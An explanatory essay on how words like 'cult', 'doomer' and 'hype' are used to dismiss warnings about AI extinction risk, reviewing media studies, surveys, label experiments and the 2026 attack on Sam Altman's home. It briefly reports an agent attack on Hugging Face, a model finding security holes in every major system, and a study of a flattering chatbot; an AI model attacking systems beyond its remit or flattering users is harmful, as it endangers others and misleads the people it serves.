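The many studies of AI "hype" examine whether journalists oversell AI, not how often journalists dismiss warnings as hype. Their findings also conflict. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a mostly cautious tone in 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published before the generative AI boom. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers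 from June 2020 to September 2023 that also found more critical coverage than people had assumed.

The Reuters Institute article also refers to "wild claims about possible future existential risk". The phrase scorns the warnings without calling anyone a name, so a search for the labels would miss it. Similarly, the title of *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia* (2025), a study of fear in news headlines, implies that the fear is irrational.

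### Counting religious language about climate change

In *The use of religious metaphors by UK newspapers*, Woods, Fernández and Coen (2012) counted articles in British national newspapers that described climate change in religious terms. They searched coverage from July 2003 to July 2008 for articles indexed under climate change or global warming that contained any word beginning with "religio". The search returned roughly 850 articles. They read these and kept the 122 that used religion as a metaphor, or about one in seven. An automated word count would mostly have picked up articles that mentioned religion in other ways.

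They judged 57% of the 122 articles to be critical of climate change, meaning sceptical that it exists, that humans cause it, or that anyone needs to cut emissions. Another 18% were sympathetic. The split between newspapers was large:

| Newspaper | Articles with a religious metaphor | Share critical of climate change |
|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mail* | 25 | 84% |
| *The Daily Telegraph* | 22 | 68% |
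| *The Times* | 21 | 62% |
| *The Independent* | 13 | 31% |
| *The Guardian* | 19 | 21% |

Woods and colleagues also recorded the two things each metaphor compared, and found 453 such pairings. Writers most often called climate change or environmentalism a "religion". They called environmentalists "priests" or "zealots", and critics "heretics". Some applied the metaphor to the other side, like the *Independent* columnist who wrote that people who deny climate change "resemble the faithful". "Cult" appears only four times in the published table. The study probably undercounts it, because the search would have missed an article that called environmentalism a cult but contained no word beginning with "religio".

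The study has other weaknesses. The coders agreed only moderately on whether an article was critical (0.485 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they tested this on just 22 articles. The 57% is therefore less reliable than it looks, although the gap between the *Mail* and *The Guardian* is probably too large for coding errors to explain. The researchers also included articles that merely reported somebody else's metaphor, so their totals don't separate a newspaper's own scorn from scorn it quoted. And without the total number of climate articles in each year, nobody can tell whether the rise from 5 articles in the first year to 52 in the fourth happened because the metaphor became more popular or just because there was more news about the climate.

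An equivalent count for AI would need to cover news, podcasts and social media from 2022 to the present, including articles behind paywalls. Coders would have to read each use of "cult", "doomer", "hype", "hoax" and the other labels, and record whether it referred to the people who warn about AI or the people who build it, whether the journalist used the word or quoted it, and who the speaker was. They would also need the number of articles about AI risk that used none of the labels, to work out how common the labels are. None of this is technically hard, and a language model could do much of the reading if people checked a sample of its work.

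### Who comes across the labels

The climate figures show that readers of different newspapers met different language, and that they met it rarely. The *Mail* ran about 21 critical articles in five years, so someone who read every issue would have seen one roughly every three months, with most of them towards the end of the period. The true number is higher because the search was narrow, but such articles did not appear daily.

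Woods and colleagues say that finding out how readers interpret the metaphor would take separate research. Yale Climate Connections' *Skeptical uses of religion in debate on climate change* (2012) asked how religious language affects public understanding, but tried to answer this by analysing more than 250 American opinion pieces, blog posts and books. These texts can show what conservative commentators wrote in places like *The Wall Street Journal* and on Fox News, but not how the language affected readers and viewers, because people who already doubted climate change may have chosen those outlets.

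There isn't even a table of labels by newspaper for AI, so we can't tell whether conservative readers have seen more mockery of AI warnings than liberal readers. The climate pattern may be a poor guide, because Marche's piece appeared in *The Guardian*, which rarely used religious language against climate science, and right-leaning American sites were printing warnings of extinction from AI.

On social media, people can join a community that already shares their view of AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared Reddit forums devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI with forums about AI in general. The partisan and debating forums had a higher rate of toxic posts, aimed at different targets. Someone who reads only a general forum therefore probably sees less abuse. But the toxicity rate is at best a rough guide to where the labels appear, because a post can be toxic without using any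 of them, or can use one, such as "doomer", politely.

A Fridman listener, by contrast, hears both sides on the same show. So do some viewers of the video creators whom AI safety groups have recently begun to pay and train. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single video that ControlAI paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

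The creators reach people who followed them for subjects other than AI risk. An eight-week fellowship that ended in Berkeley that spring took about a dozen of them, including one who had made videos about romance novels, and required 60% of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women, many from the African diaspora, and talks about AI mainly in connection with work. Her viewers may never have read an article about doomers. If they first hear the warning from somebody they already like, the label might have less effect when they later encounter it, but it might also make them think less of her. Nobody seems to have tested either effect, and view counts don't measure how many people watched to the end or what they believed afterwards.

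Hank Green presented the sponsored video, but he told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype.

Alarming coverage of AI seems to attract readers. Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* journalist said an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. She also reports that an essay calling for a slowdown was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. She gives no figures for articles that mock the warnings, so we can't compare the two audiences.

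### Whether people use the words themselves

If the public had picked up the labels from commentators, some people might use them when explaining why they reject a warning about AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities collected such explanations in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it recruited 1,101 new people online, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One answer could count under several themes.

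| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

None of the themes was about cults, doomers or hype. About ten people fell under the most dismissive theme, science fiction, and one of them suggested that the people who worry watch too many films. A few scornful remarks fell under other themes, including ones about "catastrophic fairy tales" and "doom and gloom". But the typical objection was that climate change or war is more urgent. Among younger people, 43.3% gave other priorities as a reason, compared with 27.8% of older people.

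The question partly explains why there were so few insults. People were responding to a quoted statement, so they had little reason to comment on whoever had signed it. The statement also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which made it natural to reply that those were worse. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger.

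The answers also date from 2023, three years before the president called the risk a hoax, and people may well explain their views differently now. But extinction still seems to rank low among the public's concerns. The Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and harm to human relationships.

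A label may also have influenced people who don't mention it in their answers. Someone who doubts the danger because they read that AI risk was a cult might write only that AI will not cause extinction. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions.

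## The argument that fear of AI is a religion

Some people call the fear of AI a religion only to insult those who feel it, but there is also an argument behind the comparison. The quality of that argument matters when judging the label's effects, because someone who worries less about AI after hearing a good argument has learned something, unlike someone who only reacts to an insult.

### What scholars of religion describe

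Scholars first compared ideas about AI to religion when writing about optimists. In the 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with early Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. The writers of those texts felt out of place in the world and expected God to create a new one and resurrect the righteous in perfect bodies. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil tell the same story with evolution in God's place, and people upload their minds into computers and live on in a virtual paradise.

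The anthropologist Beth Singler found hope among members of a philosophical society, which held a two-day conference at a British university for about 60 people, mostly students. Speakers wanted technology to abolish suffering, and expected humans to turn into something else and leave the Earth. She found despair on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued there that a future superintelligence might torment everyone who had known it was possible and failed to help build it, even people who were already dead. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members said they had heard this sort of argument in Sunday school.

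Few of these people were religious. In a 2016 survey, 84% of LessWrong members who answered the question held no religious views. When Singler suggested at the conference that people's search for an ultimate moral truth sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. She does not conclude that they are wrong about machines. In her view, asking only whether a prophecy comes true misses what it expresses about people's present failings.

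In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious themes among Reddit users. They searched six forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "digital immortality" and "AI cult", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. A language model extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from these, and a program grouped similar statements into 29 clusters. Some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, some consulted ChatGPT like an oracle, and some Christians wondered whether AI would produce the Antichrist.

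The study can't show how common such talk is, because the researchers selected posts for religious language. They argue that the users' own religious words confirm that the researchers did not impose the religious framing, but their search terms made such words likely to appear. Some of the statements are jokes. One user says he stays polite to chatbots so that the AI revolution will spare him, and another calls the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", a phrase first used to mock people who believed in it.

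The philosopher Émile Torres compiled the list of seven related movements with Timnit Gebru. In RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres makes the broader claim that together they form a "secular religion" with its own versions of immortality, paradise and resurrection (by freezing the dead). On this view, people who warn about AI and people who want to build it faster belong to the same religion, despite their disagreements. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that the framework is "highly polemical" and ignores much of the history of AI.

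### From resemblance to dismissal

All of this is descriptive, so someone can accept that stories about AI have the same structure as stories about the Last Judgement and still fear AI. Torres, for example, thinks that any attempt to realise the techno-utopian dream would end in human extinction.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, takes the further step. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world and concludes from the similarities that the AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as a sign of ancient anxieties. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

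1. Warnings of an AI catastrophe resemble prophecies of the end of the world.
2. Such prophecies have always failed.
3. Close resemblance is evidence of a common cause, so the AI warnings probably come from the same anxieties as the prophecies, and not from facts about machines.
4. The warnings therefore deserve little belief.

Nothing here is silly, and a track record is a sensible thing to ask about.

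### How close the resemblance is

Thelot divides the typical prophecy into six steps: a fallen world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, our bodies are flawed, we are promised that technology will free us from them, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens to kill everyone, a brilliant researcher makes it safe, and an age of abundance begins.

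Much of this story is told by the people building AI, who make the promise in the second step and expect the abundance in the sixth. Yudkowsky's current warning largely stops at the fourth, where everyone dies, including believers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he asks for a treaty to gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If resemblance to prophecy counts against a forecast, it counts at least as much against the promise of paradise. This is a problem for Andreessen, whose essay on the AI-risk "cult" is titled *Why AI Will Save the World*.

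The steps are also loosely defined. Thelot allows the rescue to be scientists diverting an asteroid, so an accurate asteroid warning would fit most of the pattern. Woods and colleagues found that British newspapers also described climate science as a religion, but the planet kept warming roughly as the models had projected.

Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that many people who warn about AI also believe it could bring a kind of salvation. In 2000 Yudkowsky described the singularity as a good thing that people should help bring about. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who rejects Torres's framework, told RNS that many safety advocates expect AI to be able either to kill everyone or to build a home in space for "immortal superbeings". Warnings about other disasters, such as asteroid strikes, don't usually come with a promise of eternal life. The resemblance to religion therefore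 seems real for one part of the movement. The one-sentence statement on extinction made no such promise, so the resemblance is much weaker for the academics and retired admirals who signed it.

### Two hundred failed prophecies

Whether "such prophecies" have always failed depends on which predictions are counted. Most entries on Thelot's list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Yudkowsky prefers to compare his warning to the fear of nuclear war. People in 1945 worried that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. They treated this as an ordinary fact about the world and built an international system to limit the spread of the weapons. The war they feared has not happened, but hardly anyone considers them a cult for having feared it.

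Past forecasts about AI are another candidate, probably the most relevant. Many were too optimistic. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most AI researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and a Japanese programme that cost $850 million ended in 1992 well short of its goals. More recently, progress has often exceeded expectations. Yudkowsky points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found security holes in every major operating system and browser. He writes that in 2024 people would have dismissed as fantasy a model that could take down the US power grid. His example concerns hacking and is little evidence of whether machines will turn on us, but it suggests that the failure of old AI forecasts is a poor reason to ignore new ones.

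The record of failed prophecies can't show whether prophecies of total extinction are ever right. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will find a failure rate of 100% in either case.

This objection is sound but proves less than it seems to. Many of the prophets on the list expected Christ to return or God to judge the world, and people would have noticed if either had happened. More importantly, survivorship hides only the prophecies that came true. We can still see all the false alarms, and 200 of them show how readily people predict the end when it isn't near. That is enough to justify some suspicion of the next prediction, though it falls well short of showing that the prediction is false.

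### Causes and reasons

Two stories can also resemble each other without a common cause. Anyone who wants to prevent a disaster has to describe the danger, urge people to act, and offer some hope that acting will help, since the warning would otherwise be pointless. Any such warning therefore fits half of Thelot's pattern.

There is some evidence that particular people's worry about AI has a religious cause. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith and then took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Torres said it filled "a religion-shaped hole". But one person's history can't show how most people came to worry about AI.

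The belief that AI is dangerous would not be false just because it came from religion or membership of a cult. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true.

Critics answer that the origins of a warning still affect how far to trust the people giving it. Duncan makes a version of this point when he argues that the rationalist community's "salvation stories" matter now that its alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether their arguments are sound.

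### Arguments that don't need the story

Those arguments are mostly about engineering. Yudkowsky explains that programmers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, rather than writing the AI's behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers what else the system will do. Methods that control today's systems may fail on much more capable ones. Engineers normally learn from such failures and try again, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that can kill everyone.

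The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book into three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review says the book also relies on two other premises that it barely defends. These claims don't become more or less likely because Christians also expect the world to end. Any of them could be wrong, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open.

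Critics can reply that the technical case is too weak to stand without the story. In the *Reason* magazine article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) asks for extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim and complains that the book doesn't supply it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They say they would like to answer these critics but can find no standard argument to respond to.

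Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer the most systematic support for this complaint. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". One paper, for example, stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. However, they left out the books, blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place, so their verdict doesn't cover some of the best-known arguments. They also think the whole subject draws attention away from present harms, and they get some of the politics wrong, crediting Andreessen, who dismisses such fears, with helping to move AI risk to the centre of US policy.

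These are better objections than the comparison with religion, because they would apply whatever the personalities or motives of the people who warn about AI. The comparison can still be useful to a critic who has already found the technical case weak. Such a critic has to explain why so many clever people accept it, and a need for meaning is one possible explanation.

### How much a reader should change their mind

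The comparison therefore seems to carry some evidence, but probably not much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what "not much" means:

odds after = odds before × (share of true warnings with a religious shape ÷ share of false warnings with a religious shape).

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of true warnings about human extinction and 90% of false ones would take the form of a prophecy. These two shares are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. With them, the odds fall to 1 to 13.5, or about 7%. If every warning of extinction takes this form, the reader should stay at 10%. To justify a fall to 1%, the form would have to be eleven times as common among false warnings as among true ones, which is hard to believe.

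A fall from 10% to 7% is the same 3-point effect as in the earlier example of the woman who reads about "doomers". If an experimenter found such a fall after showing people the religious comparison, some or all of it might be a reasonable response to evidence, so the experimenter could not simply call it manipulation. A fall to zero would be harder to defend, and so would a further fall each time someone heard the same comparison, since repeating an argument adds nothing new. The word "cult" alone gives a reader far less to reason with than Geraci's comparison of texts. Its effect on a speaker's credibility is a separate question for experiments.

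Researchers could partly separate reasoning from taking sides by also asking readers about optimists' forecasts. The comparison to religion applies to the promise of an AI paradise at least as well as to the warning of an AI catastrophe, so readers who treat it as evidence should become a little more doubtful about both. Readers who come to doubt only the warning may have learned from the comparison which people to look down on.

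### The charge of incitement in spring 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. The authorities say he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. In January he had called himself an "AI safetyist" on a podcast and cited Yudkowsky's influence, but his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's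 SF home appears* (2026).

On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson, whose followers committed a series of murders in 1969. Andreessen had apparently made the link before. A forum post from around 2023, *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, summarises an interview in which he counted advocacy of violence among the signs that AI pessimists were an apocalyptic cult.

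Others made the charge without using the word "cult", and Wright (2026) collected several examples in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the doomers' ideas "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt thought the suspect's online posts showed a long process of radicalisation by talk of existential risk.

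Critics also pointed to earlier cases. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cited Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, who allegedly assaulted a fellow leader and then disappeared in November 2025. After callers told police that he had threatened to kill OpenAI employees, the company locked down its San Francisco offices. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* cited the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths.

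Safety groups condemned the attack quickly. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, both said that the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and held no role. If that is accurate, he was a "follower" only in the sense that he read Yudkowsky, whereas the picture of Manson suggests that he belonged to an organisation that could have given him orders.

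Yudkowsky answered at length three days after the attack. He mainly argues that even someone who accepts his whole view of the danger should expect violence to fail. If one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on, so only a law that applies everywhere could stop the race. He distinguishes such a law, which people can foresee and obey, from an attack that nobody can predict. He also ridicules the idea that a belief must be false because someone might use it to justify violence.

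The ridicule is a little unfair, since Lehane and Krishnan had blamed the doomers for the consequences of their words, a criticism they could have made even if the danger were real. The argument about futility is stronger, but it works only on people who share Yudkowsky's view of the industry. A commenter under his post suggested that the attacker might instead have reasoned that Altman is helping to drive the race, so removing him would gain time.

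Wright separates two questions that Andreessen's post treats as one. He thinks that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, and that making them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. He considers it fair to ask the factual question of whether their words make violence more likely. But he sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than other possible causes, such as the impression that rich people are blocking regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $50 million to a political group that opposes AI rules. With only one suspect, who may be mentally ill, nobody can measure how much each possible cause contributed.

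The charge of incitement probably affects an audience differently from the argument about failed prophecies. It gives people no reason to think a catastrophe is less likely, but it gives even those who are worried about AI a reason not to be seen with anti-AI campaigners. In the terms used earlier, that would be sorting without belief change. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups give frightened people something lawful to do, and that the alternative is desperate individuals acting alone. It offers no evidence for this, but if PauseAI is right, scaring moderate people away from such groups could make violence more likely.

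## What the words "cult" and "doomer" do to a speaker's credibility

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether readers respond differently to the same AI warning when its source is called a "doomer" or "cult member" rather than a "researcher". The effect of either label on a speaker's credibility, or on belief in the danger, has therefore not been measured directly. Psychologists have run similar experiments on religious groups, political scandals and environmental campaigners. Some were small, but they suggest that insults harm a group's reputation more than they reduce belief in a claim.

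### One story, three groups

In *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), Jeffery Pfeifer examined whether people judge a cult by what it does or by what it is called. Participants read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. The descriptions were identical except for the group's name, which was either the Moonies (followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon), the Marines or the Catholic Church. The name significantly affected how participants rated both the group's methods and the young man.

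So the name changed how participants judged the group. But the young man made no claim for them to believe or doubt, so the experiment can't show whether they would have discounted a warning from him. It also compared three real organisations rather than testing the word "cult", and someone who rates the Moonies harshly may be remembering news reports about them. Pfeifer found that people's knowledge of cults came mainly from indirect sources. The same must be true of AI safety groups, since very few people have met a member of one.

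Paul Olson's survey in Nebraska, *The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006), came closer to testing the word itself. People saw a "cult" more negatively than a "new religious movement" or a "new Christian church". Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, report a similar pattern from a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses. "Cult" was a common word that people viewed negatively, while "new religious movement" was less commonly used and more likely to seem neutral. One respondent, however, defined a new religious movement as "literally the same as a Cult". The survey was advertised on social media, so the respondents may not be typical.

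These two surveys measured attitudes to a kind of group, not to what its members say. They also asked about religion, where "cult" has its most sinister meaning. Thomas and Graham-Hyde cite a count of the word's uses in American newspapers of the 1990s, which ranged from cult films to cults of personality. A reader who sees "the cult of AI safety" in passing may take it as a joke about enthusiasts, but Andreessen's comparison with the Peoples Temple is harder to take that way.

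### When a claim gets the insult

The label "conspiracy theory" applies to a claim rather than a group, and scholars had long assumed that it makes people dismiss the claim. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption. He ran two experiments to test it on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various statements were from 1 to 5. Fifteen statements were general suspicions about cover-ups and abuses of power. Five described real events, such as government mind-control experiments on citizens without their consent. The questions called each statement either a "conspiracy theory" or an "idea", chosen at random. The general suspicions averaged 2.46 with either label. The real events averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that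 could easily be due to chance.

People may already have made up their minds about the claims in the first experiment, so for the second Wood invented a scandal in Canada, whose politics his American participants probably didn't follow closely. He showed 802 people a short news article in which Canada's ruling party denied spending public money on its re-election campaign. The headline referred to either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Readers then rated how likely, plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the accusations were, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.81 with the "Conspiracy Theories" headline and 4.89 with the "Corruption Allegations" headline. Readers who tended to believe in conspiracies reacted to the label in much the same way as those who didn't.

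This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. The margin of error on the 0.08-point difference runs from −0.07 to +0.23, so the label could have lowered belief by up to about 4% of the scale. In the British experiment on basic income, the note saying that ChatGPT had written an article lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about that much.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and more questions, such as whether other people would take each statement seriously or ridicule someone who believed it. Of 14 comparisons, one showed a difference (p = 0.042), which is about what chance would produce. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of nearly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers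 vary, so it adds only a little to Wood's evidence.

At the end of the survey, Douglas and colleagues asked participants what it had called the statements. Forty-two people who had read about "ideas" answered "conspiracy theories", while only one person made the opposite mistake. Many participants had apparently supplied the insult themselves, although excluding everyone who answered wrongly still left no difference between the groups. Something similar may happen with AI. Someone who hears that machines could kill everyone may already think of cranks and *The Terminator*, in which case the word "doomer" would add little.

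Douglas and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether disbelieving a statement makes people more likely to call it a conspiracy theory. Among 199 people, those who believed a statement less were more in favour of using the label. In two further experiments, with 150 and 151 people, the researchers varied how believable the statements were, and participants preferred the label for the less believable ones. The label seems to be more a result of disbelief than a cause of it. If that is also true of "doomer", people who use the word will be sceptical about AI risk on average, even if the word has never persuaded anybody.

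A later team of researchers thought Wood's label had been too mild, since a single neutral use in a headline is very different from a politician using it with contempt. They asked each of 1,000 American adults to rate one of three randomly assigned statements about the assassination of John F. Kennedy on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

| Statement, shortened | Average belief in a conspiracy | Share with strong belief |
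|---|---|---|
| People other than Lee Harvey Oswald were involved | 6.25 | 47.8% |
| The "conspiracy theory" is justified: others were involved | 6.22 | 51.4% |
| The unjustified belief that others were involved is just another conspiracy theory | 4.78 | 29.6% |

The third statement lowered belief by about half a standard deviation, a far larger effect than Wood could have missed. But this version also called the belief "unjustified", so the label may not have caused the fall. The scoring is also a problem, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Agreeing with the first statement counted as believing in a conspiracy, while agreeing with the third counted as disbelieving in one, so this tendency alone would produce a gap. The researchers caution that they don't know why people moved the slider. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that open contempt persuades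 people where a bare label doesn't, although contempt may well do so.

### From lost credibility to lost belief

The word "cult" may make people think less of someone who warns about AI. Whether they then worry less about AI depends on how much their worry was based on trust in the speaker.

*Learning from and about scientists* provides evidence that trust matters. This nationally representative experiment with 2,545 people tested messages about how widely climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The messages also improved people's opinion of the scientists, especially of their skill, and this improvement accounted for up to about 40% of the messages' effect on belief. An insult that made scientists seem less skilled might undo some of that effect, though the 40% estimate assumes that nothing else raised both trust and belief.

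People can trust a source less and still follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a warning about the flattery, and others saw a blunter warning that also described its effects. The blunter warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations. But the warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed people, and people felt just as understood and cared for. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot.

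Warnings about AI are probably closer to the climate case, because most people have to take them on trust. Someone with a personal dilemma, by contrast, knows the situation better than any chatbot and may enjoy hearing that they are right.

Describing a real event can make a warning less dependent on the speaker's credibility. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script told them to worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the danger now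 seemed plausible where before it had sounded like conjecture.

Focus groups are small, and these had no comparison group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Still, the result makes sense, because calling Amodei a doomer gives people a reason to ignore him but not to dismiss an attack that happened. In the first round, participants also supported the proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a speaker who loses credibility about the danger may still win support for outside testing.

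### Campaigners people would rather not join

An insult could also work by making people who warn about AI seem unpleasant to be around. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes how Nadia Bashir and colleagues studied this with feminists and environmentalists in Canada and the United States. They first asked what people thought typical activists were like. According to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*, 228 Americans gave overwhelmingly negative answers. Common answers included "man-hating" and "unhygienic" for feminists, and "tree-hugger" and "hippie" for environmentalists.

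In one experiment, 140 Americans read an article about climate change and the need to live sustainably. A third read in the writer's profile that he held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, a third read that he organised social events to raise money for local environmental groups, and a third read nothing about activism. The first group felt less motivated to recycle or do other things for the environment than either of the other groups. In a similar experiment, students who read an article by a feminist who went to rallies were less inclined to support women's rights initiatives than those who read the same article by a milder feminist.

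Bashir's team traced the environmental result to two reactions. Readers saw the writer who held rallies as militant and eccentric, and they didn't want to associate with him. The reported results concern what readers planned to do, not how serious they thought climate change was, so they fit sorting better than belief change. If the word "doomer" has any effect, one would expect it to be roughly the same.

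The comparison is limited because Bashir's team varied what the writer did, while readers may learn nothing about a person's actions from an insult. With about 47 people in each group, the environmental experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than half a standard deviation, so it may overstate the effect it found. People can also report good intentions about recycling without acting on them.

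In the main experiment of *Do Words Matter* (2026), 1,907 people read a news-style account of climate activists and could then donate part of the money they had earned to a climate charity. Those who read a negative account gave a little less than those who read a neutral one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Reading one negative account therefore probably has at most a small effect on donations.

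Campaigning doesn't always reduce a speaker's credibility. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports an experiment in which a fictional scientist posted statements on Facebook advocating action on climate change. In five of six cases, neither the scientist nor the scientist's colleagues lost credibility. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel found that stereotypes of activists vary and that some are positive. Bashir told Lewis, who wrote about Bashir's research for the University of Toronto, that it concerns how others perceive activists, not what activists are really like. Being called a doomer might therefore affect the credibility of a professor who asks for outside testing quite differently from that of a protester who blocks OpenAI's door.

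### What "doomer" tells a listener

"Doomer" is harder to test than "cult" because it also seems to report what the speaker believes, and people disagree about what that is.

In the loosest sense of the word, a doomer is anyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Dietterich was describing the questions, but half of the respondents would count as doomers if taking a 5% chance seriously is enough to qualify.

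Some people who discuss AI risk reserve "doomer" for those who think catastrophe is likely, perhaps 80% or more. Scott Alexander, whose estimate is at most one in three, is not a doomer by that standard. The dictionary definition, someone who has given up, is even narrower.

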